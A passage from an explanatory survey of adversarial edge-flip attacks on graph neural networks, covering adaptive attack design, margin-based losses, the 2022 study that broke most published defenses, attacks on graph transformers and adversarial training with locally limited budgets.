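| A poor starting point | The search gets stuck | Restart at random or begin with flips found on another model |

To handle randomness, the attacker should keep the seed fixed when differentiating through training, as with GRAND, and vary it when working on finished models and retraining later, as with Pro-GNN.

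Some repairs to a defense's gradients change what the model computes. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed a gradient for every candidate edge in the Soft Median, so they computed the distance from a neighborhood's median for all nodes in the graph, which altered the weights of the real neighbors.

Clipping helps when gradients are merely too large. The attacker scales any gradient longer than a set limit down to that limit and keeps its direction. With a limit of 1, a gradient of (30, 40), which has length 50, becomes (0.6, 0.8).

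*Attack by Unlearning* (2026) describes another failure, this time in the attack itself. Some versions of PGD round to whole edges after every step, so if a step raises an edge from 0 to 0.2, rounding puts it back to 0. The remedy is to store an unrestricted number for each edge, convert it to a value between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function, and round only at the end. The PGD attacks of the 2022 study already kept fractional edges until the final sampling, so this flaw doesn't affect their results.

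### Choosing the loss

Accuracy changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The attacker therefore has to maximize a smoother loss instead. Many global attacks use cross-entropy, the usual training loss. For a single node, it is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class.

An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy uses much of the budget on nodes that are already misclassified. Lowering such a node's probability for the correct class from 0.01 to 0.001 raises cross-entropy by 2.3 and leaves accuracy unchanged. Lowering another node's probability from 0.55 to 0.45 raises cross-entropy by only 0.2, even though it changes the prediction if there are two classes. Geisler and colleagues saw this in small-budget attacks on a single-layer GCN, where accuracy fell in the first rounds and then recovered almost to its original level while cross-entropy kept rising.

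Margins measure how close a node is to a change of class. Let $z_c$ be the model's score for class $c$ before the softmax (its logit), $p_c$ the probability after it, and $c^*$ the correct class. The three margins are

$$\text{logit margin} = \max_{c \ne c^*} z_c - z_{c^*}, \qquad \text{probability margin} = \max_{c \ne c^*} p_c - p_{c^*},$$

$$\text{tanh margin} = \tanh\Big(\max_{c \ne c^*} z_c - z_{c^*}\Big).$$

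All three are negative for a correctly classified node and positive for a misclassified one. The table shows how much each loss rises in three two-class cases. It includes the Carlini–Wagner loss as Xu and colleagues used it for graphs, which is the logit margin cut off at zero.

| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | Carlini–Wagner | Probability margin | Tanh margin |
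| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 to 0.001 (already wrong) | 2.30 | 2.31 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 0.55 to 0.45 (becomes wrong) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 to 0.95 (stays right) | 0.04 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 0.08 | 0.005 |

Only the probability margin and the tanh margin rise most when accuracy falls. The Carlini–Wagner loss ignores nodes that are already misclassified, but an attacker who uses it may spend the whole budget on nodes the model classifies confidently, without changing any prediction.

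The logit margin is good enough for a local attack, because there is only one node to attack. Cross-entropy can be misleading even for a single node if there are more than two classes. If the correct class has probability 0.40 and two others have 0.30 each, the prediction is right and cross-entropy is 0.92. If the correct class has 0.45 and the others have 0.50 and 0.05, the prediction is wrong, but cross-entropy is only 0.80.

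Geisler and colleagues also derived the properties that a loss for global attacks should have. They assumed that the attacked nodes' neighborhoods don't overlap and that the number of edge changes needed to change a prediction depends only on its margin. Under these assumptions, an attacker causes the most errors by starting with the correctly classified nodes closest to the decision boundary. Masked cross-entropy, which averages over only the correctly classified nodes, prioritizes nodes in this order when there are two classes. In a greedy gradient attack on Pubmed, using it lowered the GCN's accuracy about twice as much as using ordinary cross-entropy.

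With PGD, however, masked cross-entropy hardly helped. Whenever the fractional flips add up to more than the budget, PGD subtracts the same amount from all of them. A flip keeps its weight only if its gradient makes up for the subtraction. Under masked cross-entropy, that gradient vanishes as soon as the node the flip targets is misclassified. The flip then loses weight until the node is classified correctly again, and the cycle repeats.

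The tanh margin avoids this because its slope falls gradually. The slope is still 0.96 at a logit margin of 0.2, just past the boundary, then falls to 0.07 at a margin of 2 and almost zero at 4.6. PGD therefore pushes a node safely past the boundary before using the budget on other nodes.

### The strongest attacks, and the work they took

Mujkanovic and colleagues ran several attacks in each setting and kept the most damaging result at every budget. No single attack was best everywhere:

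| Setting | Usually strongest | Other results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global evasion | PGD | FGA was weak except against SVD-GCN |
| Global poisoning | Meta-PGD, slightly ahead of Metattack | Flips from an evasion attack did surprisingly well |
| Local evasion | Greedy Brute Force | PGD was close behind |
| Local poisoning, with flips from evasion attacks | Greedy Brute Force | PGD and Nettack were better against some defenses |

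The tanh margin and probability margin losses gave the strongest global attacks in almost every case. For most targets of the local attacks, several methods needed equally few edge flips. Using the defense's weights in Nettack instead of a surrogate model's rarely made the attack stronger, probably because Nettack's linear model still left out most of the defense.

The attack's settings also mattered. Metattack was among the best poisoning attacks when the unrolled training used plain gradient descent, but with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, it did worse than reusing edge flips from an evasion attack. A researcher who tried only the Adam version could easily have overestimated a defense.

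Building a successful attack took half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN. Attacks on some other defenses needed several adjustments, which took time to develop but can be reused. Mujkanovic and colleagues think the total effort is hard to measure, and they argue that anyone who proposes a defense should make a reasonable effort to break it. Three days is short compared with the time it takes to develop a new defense. But these figures come from successful attacks, so researchers can't use them to decide when to stop trying to break a defense that still holds.

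### Attacks on graph transformers

Graph transformers need further changes before PGD can attack them. Their attention mechanism lets every node use information from every other node, whether or not an edge joins them, with weights computed from the nodes' vectors. The model receives information about edges through positional encodings, which are extra inputs that describe a node's place in the graph, and in some models also through changes to the attention weights. Many of these components work only with whole edges. For example, a model may look up a learned vector for each node's degree, but its table has no entry for a degree of 3.2, which PGD's fractional edges can produce.

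Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, built adaptive attacks for five such models. They set three requirements for the differentiable copy of the model that the attacker uses. It must give the original predictions on any graph with whole edges, change continuously between such graphs, and not take much more time or memory. Their main repairs were:

- **Degrees.** The copy mixes the two nearest entries of the table. For a degree of 3.2, it takes 80 percent of the vector for 3 and 20 percent of the vector for 4.
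- **Shortest paths.** An edge of weight $w$ gets the length $1/w$, so a whole edge has length 1 and a missing edge is infinitely long. The copy interpolates between the model's settings for whole distances.
- **Attention to neighbors only.** The copy adds $\ln w$ to the attention score $s$ of an edge. Since $e^{s + \ln w} = w\,e^s$, an edge of weight 0.5 counts half as much before the weights are rescaled, and a missing edge drops out.
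- **Eigenvectors.** Some encodings use the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the Laplacian, a matrix built from the graph's edges and degrees. Their exact gradients are as unstable as those of SVD-GCN. Foth and colleagues estimate the change instead. An eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ with eigenvector $u_i$ becomes roughly $\lambda_i + u_i^\top(\delta L)\,u_i$, where $\delta L$ is the change in the Laplacian, and a similar formula covers the eigenvectors.

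Encodings based on random walks needed no repair, because the probabilities of a walk already vary smoothly with the edge weights.

The path repair still leaves a region where the distance is flat. If two nodes are four edges apart, a new edge between them shortens the distance only once its weight exceeds 0.25. Below that weight, the attacker gets a gradient only through other parts of the model, such as the node degrees.

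Foth and colleagues tested evasion attacks on sets of small graphs. CLUSTER contains artificial graphs with six groups of nodes, and the model has to assign each node to its group. Gossipcop contains trees of retweets about celebrity news, and the model has to detect fake stories. There the attacker adds real users from other trees. These are some of the accuracies from their tests of individual repairs, with a budget of 1 percent of the edges on CLUSTER and 10 percent on Gossipcop:

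| Model and data | Clean | Random baseline | Best gradient attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graphormer, CLUSTER | 77.9% | 66.5% | 46.8% |
| GRIT, CLUSTER | 79.0% | 69.1% | 44.1% |
| SAN, CLUSTER | 76.1% | 65.7% | 53.9% |
| Graphormer, Gossipcop | 98.0% | 61.5% | 38.0% |
| SAN, Gossipcop | 98.0% | 87.5% | 89.5% |

Using all the repairs together did not always produce the strongest attack. For Graphormer on CLUSTER, the combination that did the most damage became the weakest when the attacker could not change edges attached to the labeled nodes. Foth and colleagues advise trying the repairs one at a time.

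On the fake news data, an ordinary GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers. SAN also seemed surprisingly robust, but that result is doubtful because the gradient attack against it did no better than random changes on Gossipcop. On a third dataset, of Reddit discussions, edge flips found by attacking a GCN harmed SAN more than the attack designed for SAN did. Foth and colleagues suspect that their eigenvector estimate adds noise to the gradients or makes the search harder. They ranked the models by the strongest of all their attacks, including transferred ones, which reduces the risk of overestimating a model's robustness but doesn't remove it.

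Edge flips found on one transformer often worked on others, and worked better than flips found on a GCN. Foth and colleagues recommend first testing a new transformer with flips found on other transformers, before designing an attack for it.

### Searching without gradients

An attacker can also avoid gradient problems by searching without gradients. *EvA* (2025) uses an evolutionary search, which keeps several candidate sets of edge flips, tests them on the model, and alters the best ones to make new candidates. The search needs only the model's outputs, so the attacker doesn't have to work around thresholds and unstable decompositions or round fractional edges. Unlike Greedy Brute Force, it can also attack a whole test set.

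In the paper's own tests, *EvA* did more damage than recent gradient-based attacks. If this also holds for defended models, many robust accuracies measured with PGD are too high, including those in the 2022 study. A fair comparison would give both attacks the same computing time, because an evolutionary search may need many more runs of the model.

Some other gradient-free attacks are not adaptive. Mafi and colleagues list one from 2024 that chooses nodes by a voting scheme based on the graph's structure, and one from 2025 that looks for critical positions in small subgraphs. An attack that selects edges from the graph alone makes the same choices regardless of the defense. According to *EvA*, earlier attacks of this kind were much weaker than PR-BCD.

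## What the 2022 study found

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted the 49 defenses in their survey by how they work, and tested one or two from most categories.

| Approach | Papers in the survey | Defenses tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cleaning the graph before training | 7 | Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN |
| Learning a better graph during training | 4 | Pro-GNN |
| Robust training, such as adversarial training | 10 | none |
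| Other changes to training | 10 | GRAND |
| Weighting edges by a rule | 5 | GNNGuard |
| Weighting edges with a probabilistic model | 6 | RGCN |
| Robust aggregation | 4 | Soft-Median-GDC |
| Miscellaneous | 3 | none |

The 2022 study included two defenses from the first category because Jaccard-GCN filters edges by the words in the papers, while SVD-GCN uses only the graph's structure. The selection favored highly cited papers with public code. The study included one defense from every other category except robust training, so its results don't apply to about a fifth of the published defenses.

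The researchers chose the seven defenses before running any experiments and reported the results for all of them. Otherwise, a reader might suspect that they had tested many more and reported only those that broke.

The researchers used two graphs, Cora ML and Citeseer, and split each at random five times, with 10 percent of the nodes for training, 10 percent for validation and 80 percent for testing. They tested every defense against local and global attacks, as poisoning and as evasion. For the local attacks, they drew 120 target nodes per split, 20 from each of six groups that ranged from nodes with one neighbor to nodes with 15 to 25 neighbors.

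Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned the defenses to improve robustness against the adaptive attacks without changing clean accuracy. They tuned the GCN in the same way, so that a defense could not beat it through better settings alone. They also attacked the untuned defenses to confirm that the tuning had helped.

For the non-adaptive comparison, the 2022 study attacked a GCN with ordinary settings and then tested each defense on the altered graph. The local version always used Nettack. The global version ran several attacks and transferred whichever did the most damage to the GCN at each budget. Most papers transfer a single attack, so this comparison was probably harder on the defenses than their original tests, and the gap between its results and the adaptive ones is smaller than it would be with the usual procedure.

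### From many attacks to one score

Mujkanovic and colleagues plot the lowest accuracy found within each budget and call this curve the envelope. If three attacks with a budget of 4 percent leave a model with 78, 77 and 76 percent accuracy, the envelope at that budget is 76 percent. If the best attack found at 5 percent leaves 77 percent accuracy, the envelope stays at 76, because an attacker with the larger budget could use the smaller attack. They also tested each model against the edge flips found for every other model, which rarely lowered the curve by much.

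The relative area under the curve (RAUC) measures how far this envelope lies above the accuracy of an MLP. Take an invented model whose accuracy falls in a straight line from 85 percent on the clean graph to 65 percent at a budget of 15 percent, and an MLP that also reaches 65 percent. The area between them is a triangle:

$$\tfrac12 \times 20 \times 15 = 150.$$

A perfect model would cover an area of $35 \times 15 = 525$ over the same budgets, so the scaled RAUC is 150/525, or about 29 percent. If the accuracy fell to 65 percent at half that budget, the RAUC would be 14 percent. A defense that starts at 70 percent and reaches 65 percent at a budget of 15 percent loses only 5 points of accuracy, but its RAUC is 7 percent because it starts out barely more accurate than the MLP.

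RAUC stops at the MLP's accuracy, so nobody has to choose a maximum budget for global attacks. For local attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues used the ordinary area under the curve (AUC), because a budget of 200 percent of a target node's degree was enough to break virtually all targets.

### How much robustness remained

On average, the area under the curve (RAUC or AUC) was 40 percent lower under adaptive attacks than under non-adaptive ones, which is not the same as a 40-point drop in accuracy. The results on Citeseer were similar. The drop was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in 85 percent of all cases.

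The table gives the RAUC on Cora ML in percent. The "GCN's flips" columns use the strongest global attack on the tuned GCN, and the "own flips" columns use the strongest attack built for the model in that row.

| Model | Poisoning, GCN's flips | Poisoning, own flips | Evasion, GCN's flips | Evasion, own flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 12 | 12 | 21 | 21 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 20 | 10 | 31 | 18 |
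| SVD-GCN | 15 | 2 | 28 | 2 |
| Pro-GNN | 14 | 10 | 27 | 21 |
| GNNGuard | 26 | 10 | 39 | 15 |
| RGCN | 15 | 11 | 28 | 22 |
| GRAND | 16 | 13 | 36 | 23 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 18 | 12 | 40 | 29 |

Every defense beats the GCN in both settings when the edge flips are chosen to attack the GCN. But GNNGuard drops from 39 to 15 percent under evasion, well below the GCN, when the flips are chosen to attack GNNGuard itself. The average drop across the seven defenses is about 43 percent under evasion and 44 percent under poisoning. Excluding SVD-GCN, which is an extreme case, the averages are still about 35 and 36 percent.

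Mujkanovic and colleagues concluded that almost half of the defenses did worse than the GCN and that most of the others made little difference. The Soft Median keeps the clearest advantage in the table, with 29 percent under evasion against the GCN's 21. GRAND leads the GCN by only 2 points under evasion. Under poisoning, all models except SVD-GCN lie between 10 and 13 percent, so even the best defense adds little.

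A global poisoning attack on Cora ML with a budget of 2.5 percent, or about 126 edges, reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to 24 percent. A global evasion attack with a budget of 5 percent reduced it to 9 percent, below the roughly 14 percent expected from picking one of the seven classes at random.

The ranking also depended on the dataset. GRAND had better results on Citeseer, and local attacks were harder to defend against on Cora ML. *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2025), a benchmark for graphs whose nodes carry text, reports that the performance of both ordinary and robust GNNs depends heavily on the type of attack and on the text encoder, the model that turns the text into numerical features.

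Image classifiers often become less accurate on clean data as they become more robust. Mujkanovic and colleagues found no such trade-off for edge attacks, and models with higher clean accuracy tended to have a higher RAUC. Part of this relationship comes from how the RAUC is calculated. In the invented example, raising the whole curve by 2 points lifts the RAUC from 29 to 34 percent, although accuracy falls just as fast under attack. The comparison also includes only eight models, most of which have little robustness. Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge that a trade-off might still appear in stronger defenses.

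### Using one model's attack on another

The columns for the GCN's flips come from a larger experiment, the transfer matrix. For each of the eight models, Mujkanovic and colleagues took the strongest global attack they had found on Cora ML and applied it to all eight models, once for poisoning and once for evasion. In 15 of the 16 resulting cases, a model's own attack did more damage than any of the seven built for other models, although some were practically tied.

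The exception was the GCN under poisoning. The attack built for it left it with a RAUC of 12 percent, while the edge flips found against Pro-GNN left it with 10 percent. These flips were also about as harmful to GRAND and the Soft Median as the attacks built for them. They harmed GNNGuard less, leaving it with a RAUC of 15 percent, compared with 10 percent under the attack built for it.

Flips found against SVD-GCN hardly harmed the other models, which all kept a RAUC between 48 and 55 percent. The global attack on SVD-GCN connected nodes that had about 20 links each, whereas the attack on the GCN used nodes with about 2, and a GCN gives little weight to well-connected neighbors. Deleting edges was also more useful against some models than others. In local attacks, deletions made up 2 percent of the flips against the GCN, 14 percent against GNNGuard and 17 percent against the Soft Median.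 Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore think one set of flips is unlikely to defeat every defense.

The 2022 study released the altered graphs as a "robustness unit test." Researchers can train a new defense on the poisoned graphs, or train it on the clean graph and test it on the evasion graphs, and compare the results with a GCN's. If any one of these graphs eliminates the defense's advantage, that shows the defense isn't robust in the worst case, without days of work on a new attack. Several of the attacks in the collection were hard to develop, including the one on Pro-GNN, so it is a more demanding test than a graph altered by Nettack or Metattack alone.

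Passing the test proves much less. Suppose SVD-GCN were a new defense and the collection didn't include the graphs built to attack it. According to the transfer matrix, its lowest RAUC on the other graphs would be 14 percent for poisoning and 25 percent for evasion, compared with 10 and 21 percent for the GCN. It would look like a modest improvement, even though its real RAUC is at most 2 percent in both settings.

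### Does the attacker know too much?

Few real attackers have a model's parameters, its training data and a description of its defenses. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, call this access "often unrealistic" and give the attacker only the training data and labels, which the attacker can use to train a surrogate model. They also exclude attacks designed to get around a particular defense. They ran more than 453,000 experiments on six graphs, with one to five changes per target.

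Under these rules, GNNGuard was the best defense on the three graphs with high homophily, followed by GRAND. With a single flip, the strongest evasion attack on Cora made the GCN misclassify 32.1 percent of the targets and GNNGuard 8.4 percent. This is consistent with the 2022 results, where GNNGuard also scored among the highest until the attacker took its filter into account.

The attacks in this benchmark seem to be much weaker than the worst case. Ngo and colleagues' simple baseline, L1D-RND, selects edges by the degree and features of nodes, without gradients or a surrogate model. In tests of defended models on high-homophily graphs, it was the strongest attack in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Ngo and colleagues therefore question how much recent attacks have improved. One likely reason the baseline did so well is that attacks optimized on a surrogate use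 much of their budget on edges that the defense suppresses.

The researchers also ran one attack, PR-BCD, directly on the defended models and found little difference from transferring it from another model. This is weak evidence that the defenses are robust, because the researchers didn't tailor the attack to them. For example, a gradient attack on an unmodified GNNGuard gets no useful gradient for the edges.

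Mujkanovic and colleagues assume that attackers have full knowledge in order to get the tightest upper bound on robustness they can, though they don't claim that real attackers know this much. They argue that a model which withstands such an attacker is less likely to have weaknesses that a real one could find, and that this could also spare the model's owner an arms race. The argument is a good one for defenses presented as robust in general. Someone who only expects poorly informed attackers may learn more from the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, provided that the attackers don't know which defense is in use.

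The study's GNNGuard result on Chameleon, a graph with low homophily, also shows why a robustness score should take the MLP into account. GNNGuard deleted every edge, so none of the attacks could change a prediction and its misclassification rate was zero. But a GNN without edges is essentially an MLP, so its RAUC would also be close to zero, which is the worst possible result on that measure.

Ngo and colleagues also criticize how targets are usually chosen. Most papers select nodes mainly by the model's confidence, which leaves out many high-degree nodes. In their own poisoning tests on undefended models, only 5 to 28 percent of high-degree targets were misclassified. This criticism applies less to the 2022 study, which sampled targets by degree and allowed more edge flips for nodes with more neighbors. In that study, the number of flips needed to break a target was usually proportional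 to its degree, while global attacks broke nodes of all degrees about equally often.

### Comparing upper bounds

The study proves that the 31 percent RAUC measured for Jaccard-GCN with the GCN's flips was far too high, since Jaccard-GCN's true RAUC under evasion is at most 18 percent. The study doesn't strictly prove that Jaccard-GCN is less robust than the GCN, because the GCN's true RAUC is at most 21 percent and a better attack might push it below 18.

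The leads of GRAND and the Soft Median are less certain than the failures of the other defenses, because a stronger attack could remove either lead. The GCN's score was not final either, as Pro-GNN's flips showed. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore advise caution and argue that whoever proposes a defense should carry the burden of proof.

### Two small graphs and a simple budget

Mujkanovic and colleagues ran their main tests on two small citation graphs because these are the most widely used and most of the defenses run too slowly on larger ones. Computing time limited Ngo and colleagues too. On the arXiv graph, with 120 hours allowed per split, they could fully evaluate only three of their attacks, and only on two undefended models.

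Results on two graphs are enough to refute a claim of general robustness, especially when the original papers used versions of the same graphs, but they don't show which defense would work best on a network of bank transfers.

Another problem is that the edge budget doesn't account for whether an altered node still belongs to its original class. For a paper with one citation, a budget of 200 percent allows two flips, enough to replace its only citation with one to a paper from another field. If the correct class depends partly on citations, changing the prediction may be reasonable, but the study counts it as an error.

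Mujkanovic and colleagues limit only the number of edges the attacker can flip, so some attacks may change a node's true class. RAUC reduces this problem for global attacks by leaving out budgets at which an MLP would do better. The problem is more serious for local attacks with large budgets, although it affects the GCN and the defenses alike. Changes in the true classes can't explain the collapse of SVD-GCN. The poisoning attack with 126 flips altered the edges of at most 252 papers, so about 90 percent of the papers kept all their citations, yet the model misclassified 76 percent of the test nodes.

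### Later tests of the same defenses

Later work has largely accepted the result. For instance, *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes earlier empirical defenses as "soon broken by adaptive attacks". The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues is much larger than the 2022 study but can't serve as a replication because it excludes the tailored attacks that study relied on.

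The direct attacks that Hou and colleagues ran for their RUNG paper come closer. Their local results on Cora ML agree with the 2022 study on Pro-GNN and the Soft Median, but GNNGuard did better than in that study and stayed ahead of the GCN. Because these attacks were local, the results don't contradict GNNGuard's poor performance under the 2022 study's global evasion attack.

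## Training on attacked graphs

The 2022 study tested none of the ten papers in its "robust training" category. The main method in that category is adversarial training, in which a network learns from graphs that an attacker has already altered. It is one of the few defenses for image classifiers that have held up over time. Its first positive results against edge attacks came mostly from a flaw in the test, but there is better evidence for a later version of the method.

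### Training against the worst graph

Ordinary training minimizes a network's error on one graph. Adversarial training minimizes the error on the worst graph within the attacker's budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\tilde A \in \Phi(A)} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde A, X)_i,\, y_i\big).$$

The sum runs over the $m$ labeled nodes. Nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly, so researchers run an attack in its place. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, use this loop:

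1. Train for ten epochs on the unaltered graph.
2. Attack the current model with 20 gradient steps.
3. Update the model's weights once, using the attacked graph.
4. Attack the graph with the validation nodes in the same way and record the model's loss there.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for up to 3,000 epochs, stop early if the validation loss has not improved for 200 epochs, and keep the weights with the lowest loss.

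Every weight update changes which edges are harmful, so the training loop runs a new attack for each update. A network trained on a single saved attacked graph only needs to handle that graph's false edges.

The attack in step 2 may miss the worst graph, and the loop then trains the model on graphs that are too easy. A low training loss therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, and the finished model still needs to be tested with a separate, strong attack.

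### The first results, and the 2022 study's reasons for skipping them

Xu and colleagues, who brought PGD to edge attacks in 2019, also used PGD for adversarial training and reported that it made GNNs more robust. They combined it with self-training, in which one model learns from the labeled nodes and predicts a class, called a pseudo-label, for every unlabeled node. A second model then starts from new random weights and trains on all nodes, treating the pseudo-labels as true.

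Mujkanovic and colleagues considered adversarial training against edge attacks an unsolved problem, because the gains so far had come from additional tricks such as self-training, and they thought it needed a separate paper. Adversarial training also requires the clean graph, which a defender no longer has after a poisoning attack.

Another obstacle was the amount of computation, because an adaptive poisoning attack has to compute gradients through the whole training run, and here every training step contains an attack. With 100 training steps and 20 attack steps in each, a single gradient for the poisoning attack would pass through 2,000 inner attack steps.

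### A perfectly robust model that ignores its input

Earlier work on adversarial training for GNNs used transductive learning, so the attacker changed the same graph that the model had seen in training, test nodes included. Gosch and colleagues point out that a defender can withstand every such attack by storing the clean graph.

Take any GNN $f_\theta$ and build a second model $g_\theta$ that discards whatever graph it receives and uses the stored one:

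$$g_\theta(\tilde A, X) = f_\theta(A, X) \quad \text{for every } \tilde A \in \Phi(A).$$

Let $L$ be the number of test nodes that a model misclassifies on the clean graph, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ the number on the worst graph within the budget. The first proposition is

$$L_{\text{adv}}(g_\theta) = L(g_\theta) = L(f_\theta).$$

This holds because $g_\theta$ gives the clean predictions of $f_\theta$ on every graph. The model loses no clean accuracy, and no edge attack can affect it.

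The second proposition says that this trick also solves the adversarial training problem. Suppose the weights $\theta^*$ give the fewest errors on the clean graph. An attacker is always free to change nothing, so $L(f_\theta) \le L_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta)$ for all weights. It follows that

$$L_{\text{adv}}(g_{\theta^*}) = \min_\theta L(f_\theta) \;\le\; \min_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta).$$

If the best possible weights leave 18 errors among 100 test papers on the clean graph, the storing model makes 18 errors under any attack. Adversarial training can't reduce the original network's worst case below 18 errors.

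The storing model is impractical because it would also ignore every genuine new citation. Gosch and colleagues argue that robustness to evasion matters mainly when a graph changes naturally and an attacker may have made some of the changes. In a test where all changes are malicious, the best strategy is to ignore them.

The 2022 study also ran its evasion tests on transductive splits. Its negative results still hold, because memorization can only make a defense look more robust, and most of the defenses failed anyway. GRAND's small lead is less certain because its consistency penalty trains the network on its own sharpened predictions for all nodes, including the test nodes in the clean graph, which resembles self-training.

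### How pseudo-labels leak the answers

Self-training can have a similar effect to storing the clean graph, although no published defense simply stored it. In the transductive setting, the unlabeled nodes include the test nodes. The first model predicts their classes from the clean graph, and the second model trains on these predictions. The second model has therefore trained on a label for every test node before the attacker changes any edges, and most of these labels are correct.

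Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, with self-training, and with both. The adversarial training used PGD with a budget of 10 percent of the edges. Most of the gain in accuracy under attack came from self-training. Adding adversarial training to self-training helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could even make the GCN less robust. They found the same pattern with other GNNs, on Citeseer, and with a training budget of 5 percent.

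They then showed how far a model could exploit the leak. They trained GPRGNN, a network that can learn how much to use the edges, with pseudo-labels and a training budget of 100 percent. The table gives its accuracy when the attacker changed as many edges as the graph contains:

| Graph | No attack | PGD | PR-BCD | FGSM, one edge at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 82.0% | 81.7% | 81.4% | 80.6% |
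| Cora-ML | 81.8% | 81.7% | 81.5% | 80.9% |
| Citeseer | 71.8% | 71.8% | 71.4% | 71.0% |

The largest drop is 1.4 points. With such a large training budget, the edges were almost useless during training, so GPRGNN learned to ignore them and classify each paper by its words, like an MLP. Ignoring the edges normally makes an MLP much less accurate, but GPRGNN stayed accurate because it had memorized pseudo-labels that a GNN had computed from the clean edges. An adversarially trained GCN lost accuracy quickly in the same test because it always averages over neighbors and can't ignore the edges.

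### New nodes at test time

Gosch and colleagues therefore moved to inductive learning. They removed the validation and test nodes from the training graph and added them only for evaluation. The quantity to minimize is now an expected value over graphs $A'$ with new nodes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{A'}\left[\,\max_{\tilde A' \in \Phi(A')} \text{number of new nodes misclassified on } \tilde A'\right].$$

Storing the training graph no longer helps, because it doesn't contain the new nodes or their edges.

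For most graphs, the training set has 20 labeled nodes per class, the validation set has another 20 per class, and the test set contains 10 percent of all nodes. The rest are unlabeled training nodes. Self-training is still allowed, but the pseudo-labels cover only these unlabeled nodes, so they contain no information about individual test nodes.

### Learning how far to look

Gosch and colleagues also concluded that a GCN is too rigid to benefit much from adversarial training. It can change how it transforms the features, but the way it averages over neighbors is fixed. GPRGNN, which Eli Chien and colleagues published in 2021, has trainable weights for this step. An MLP first turns each node's features into class scores $H$, and the network then computes

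$$\text{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k\, \hat A^k H\right),$$

where $\hat A$ is the normalized adjacency matrix with self-links. The term with $\hat A^k$ spreads the scores over $k$ steps, and $\gamma_k$ sets how much that distance counts. Gosch and colleagues used $K = 10$, which gives 11 coefficients. If only $\gamma_0$ is nonzero, the network is an MLP. If only $\gamma_1$ is, it averages once over neighbors as a GCN layer does. APPNP has the same structure, but its coefficients are fixed PageRank weights.

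In the example from the first section, the words of paper $v$ gave it a score of +0.2, and the false edge lowered its neighborhood average from +0.20 to −0.05. A filter with $\gamma_0 = \gamma_1 = 0.5$ gives an attacked score of $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times (-0.05) = +0.075$, so the predicted class does not change. The same filter can misclassify a paper whose own words are misleading. If its words score −0.3 and its neighborhood averages +0.2, the average alone gives the right class, but the filter gives −0.05, which is the wrong class. Adversarial training adjusts the coefficients to balance these two kinds of error on attacked graphs.

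The coefficients also show what a model has learned. Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN against PR-BCD, the memory-saving version of PGD. On all four citation graphs they examined, the largest coefficients were $\gamma_0$, $\gamma_2$ and, to a lesser extent, $\gamma_4$, while the odd ones were close to zero. The even terms contain much of a node's own information, because it can travel to a neighbor and back in two steps. The model had therefore learned to rely mainly on each node's own features. On a small social network, the trained model almost ignored the edges.

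### Limiting the changes at each node

Gosch and colleagues trace this behavior to the attack used in training. PR-BCD limits only the total number of changes. On their version of Cora-ML, they write, a budget of 5 percent allows 798 changes, while the average node has 5.68 links and most nodes have fewer than three. (The average degree matches the graph of Zügner and colleagues, which has 7,981 edges. Five percent of these would be 399, so the figure of 798 apparently counts each edge in both directions.)

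Under either count, the attacker can replace entire neighborhoods. When Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN with budgets of 10 and 25 percent, many of the misclassified nodes had more changed edges than they originally had neighbors. Earlier work by Gosch and others on artificial graphs had found that this many changes usually also alter a node's correct class. If a model is trained to predict the original class even then, ignoring the edges is a reasonable response.

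Their remedy is an attack called LR-BCD, which limits the changes at each node as well as the total. For most graphs, the limit is half the node's degree, rounded down, and a new edge counts against the limits of both endpoints. A paper with two or three links can gain or lose one. A paper with a single link can't gain or lose any, so LR-BCD doesn't test what one false citation does to such papers. The 2022 study's local attacks allowed edge changes numbering up to twice a node's degree.

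LR-BCD searches like PR-BCD but uses a different projection. Finding the nearest point that satisfies thousands of separate limits is a hard problem, so LR-BCD instead goes through the candidate flips from the largest value to the smallest and keeps each one that still fits. Suppose the total budget is two flips and each node may have one:

| Candidate edge | Value after the gradient step | PR-BCD | LR-BCD |
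| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $v$–$a$ | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| $v$–$b$ | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0 |
| $w$–$c$ | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| $w$–$e$ | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

PR-BCD subtracts 0.15 from every value to bring the sum down to 2, so it can still use both flips on $v$. LR-BCD keeps the edge from $v$ to $a$, which leaves only 0.1 of $v$'s limit, and drops the edge from $v$ to $b$. At the end of the attack, every selected flip counts as a whole edge, so LR-BCD would choose $v$–$a$ and $w$–$c$.

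The greedy projection in LR-BCD could make the attack weak. Gosch and colleagues checked this by running LR-BCD on Cora-ML without the per-node limits, and it did about as much damage as PR-BCD.

### How much adversarial training adds

The main tests compare models on new nodes, with every attack computed on the model under test. The table shows accuracy at an attack budget of 25 percent. Adversarial training used the attack named in the column, at a budget of 20 percent, and was combined with self-training.

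| Model | Citeseer, LR-BCD | Cora-ML, PR-BCD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 45.3% | 38.0% |
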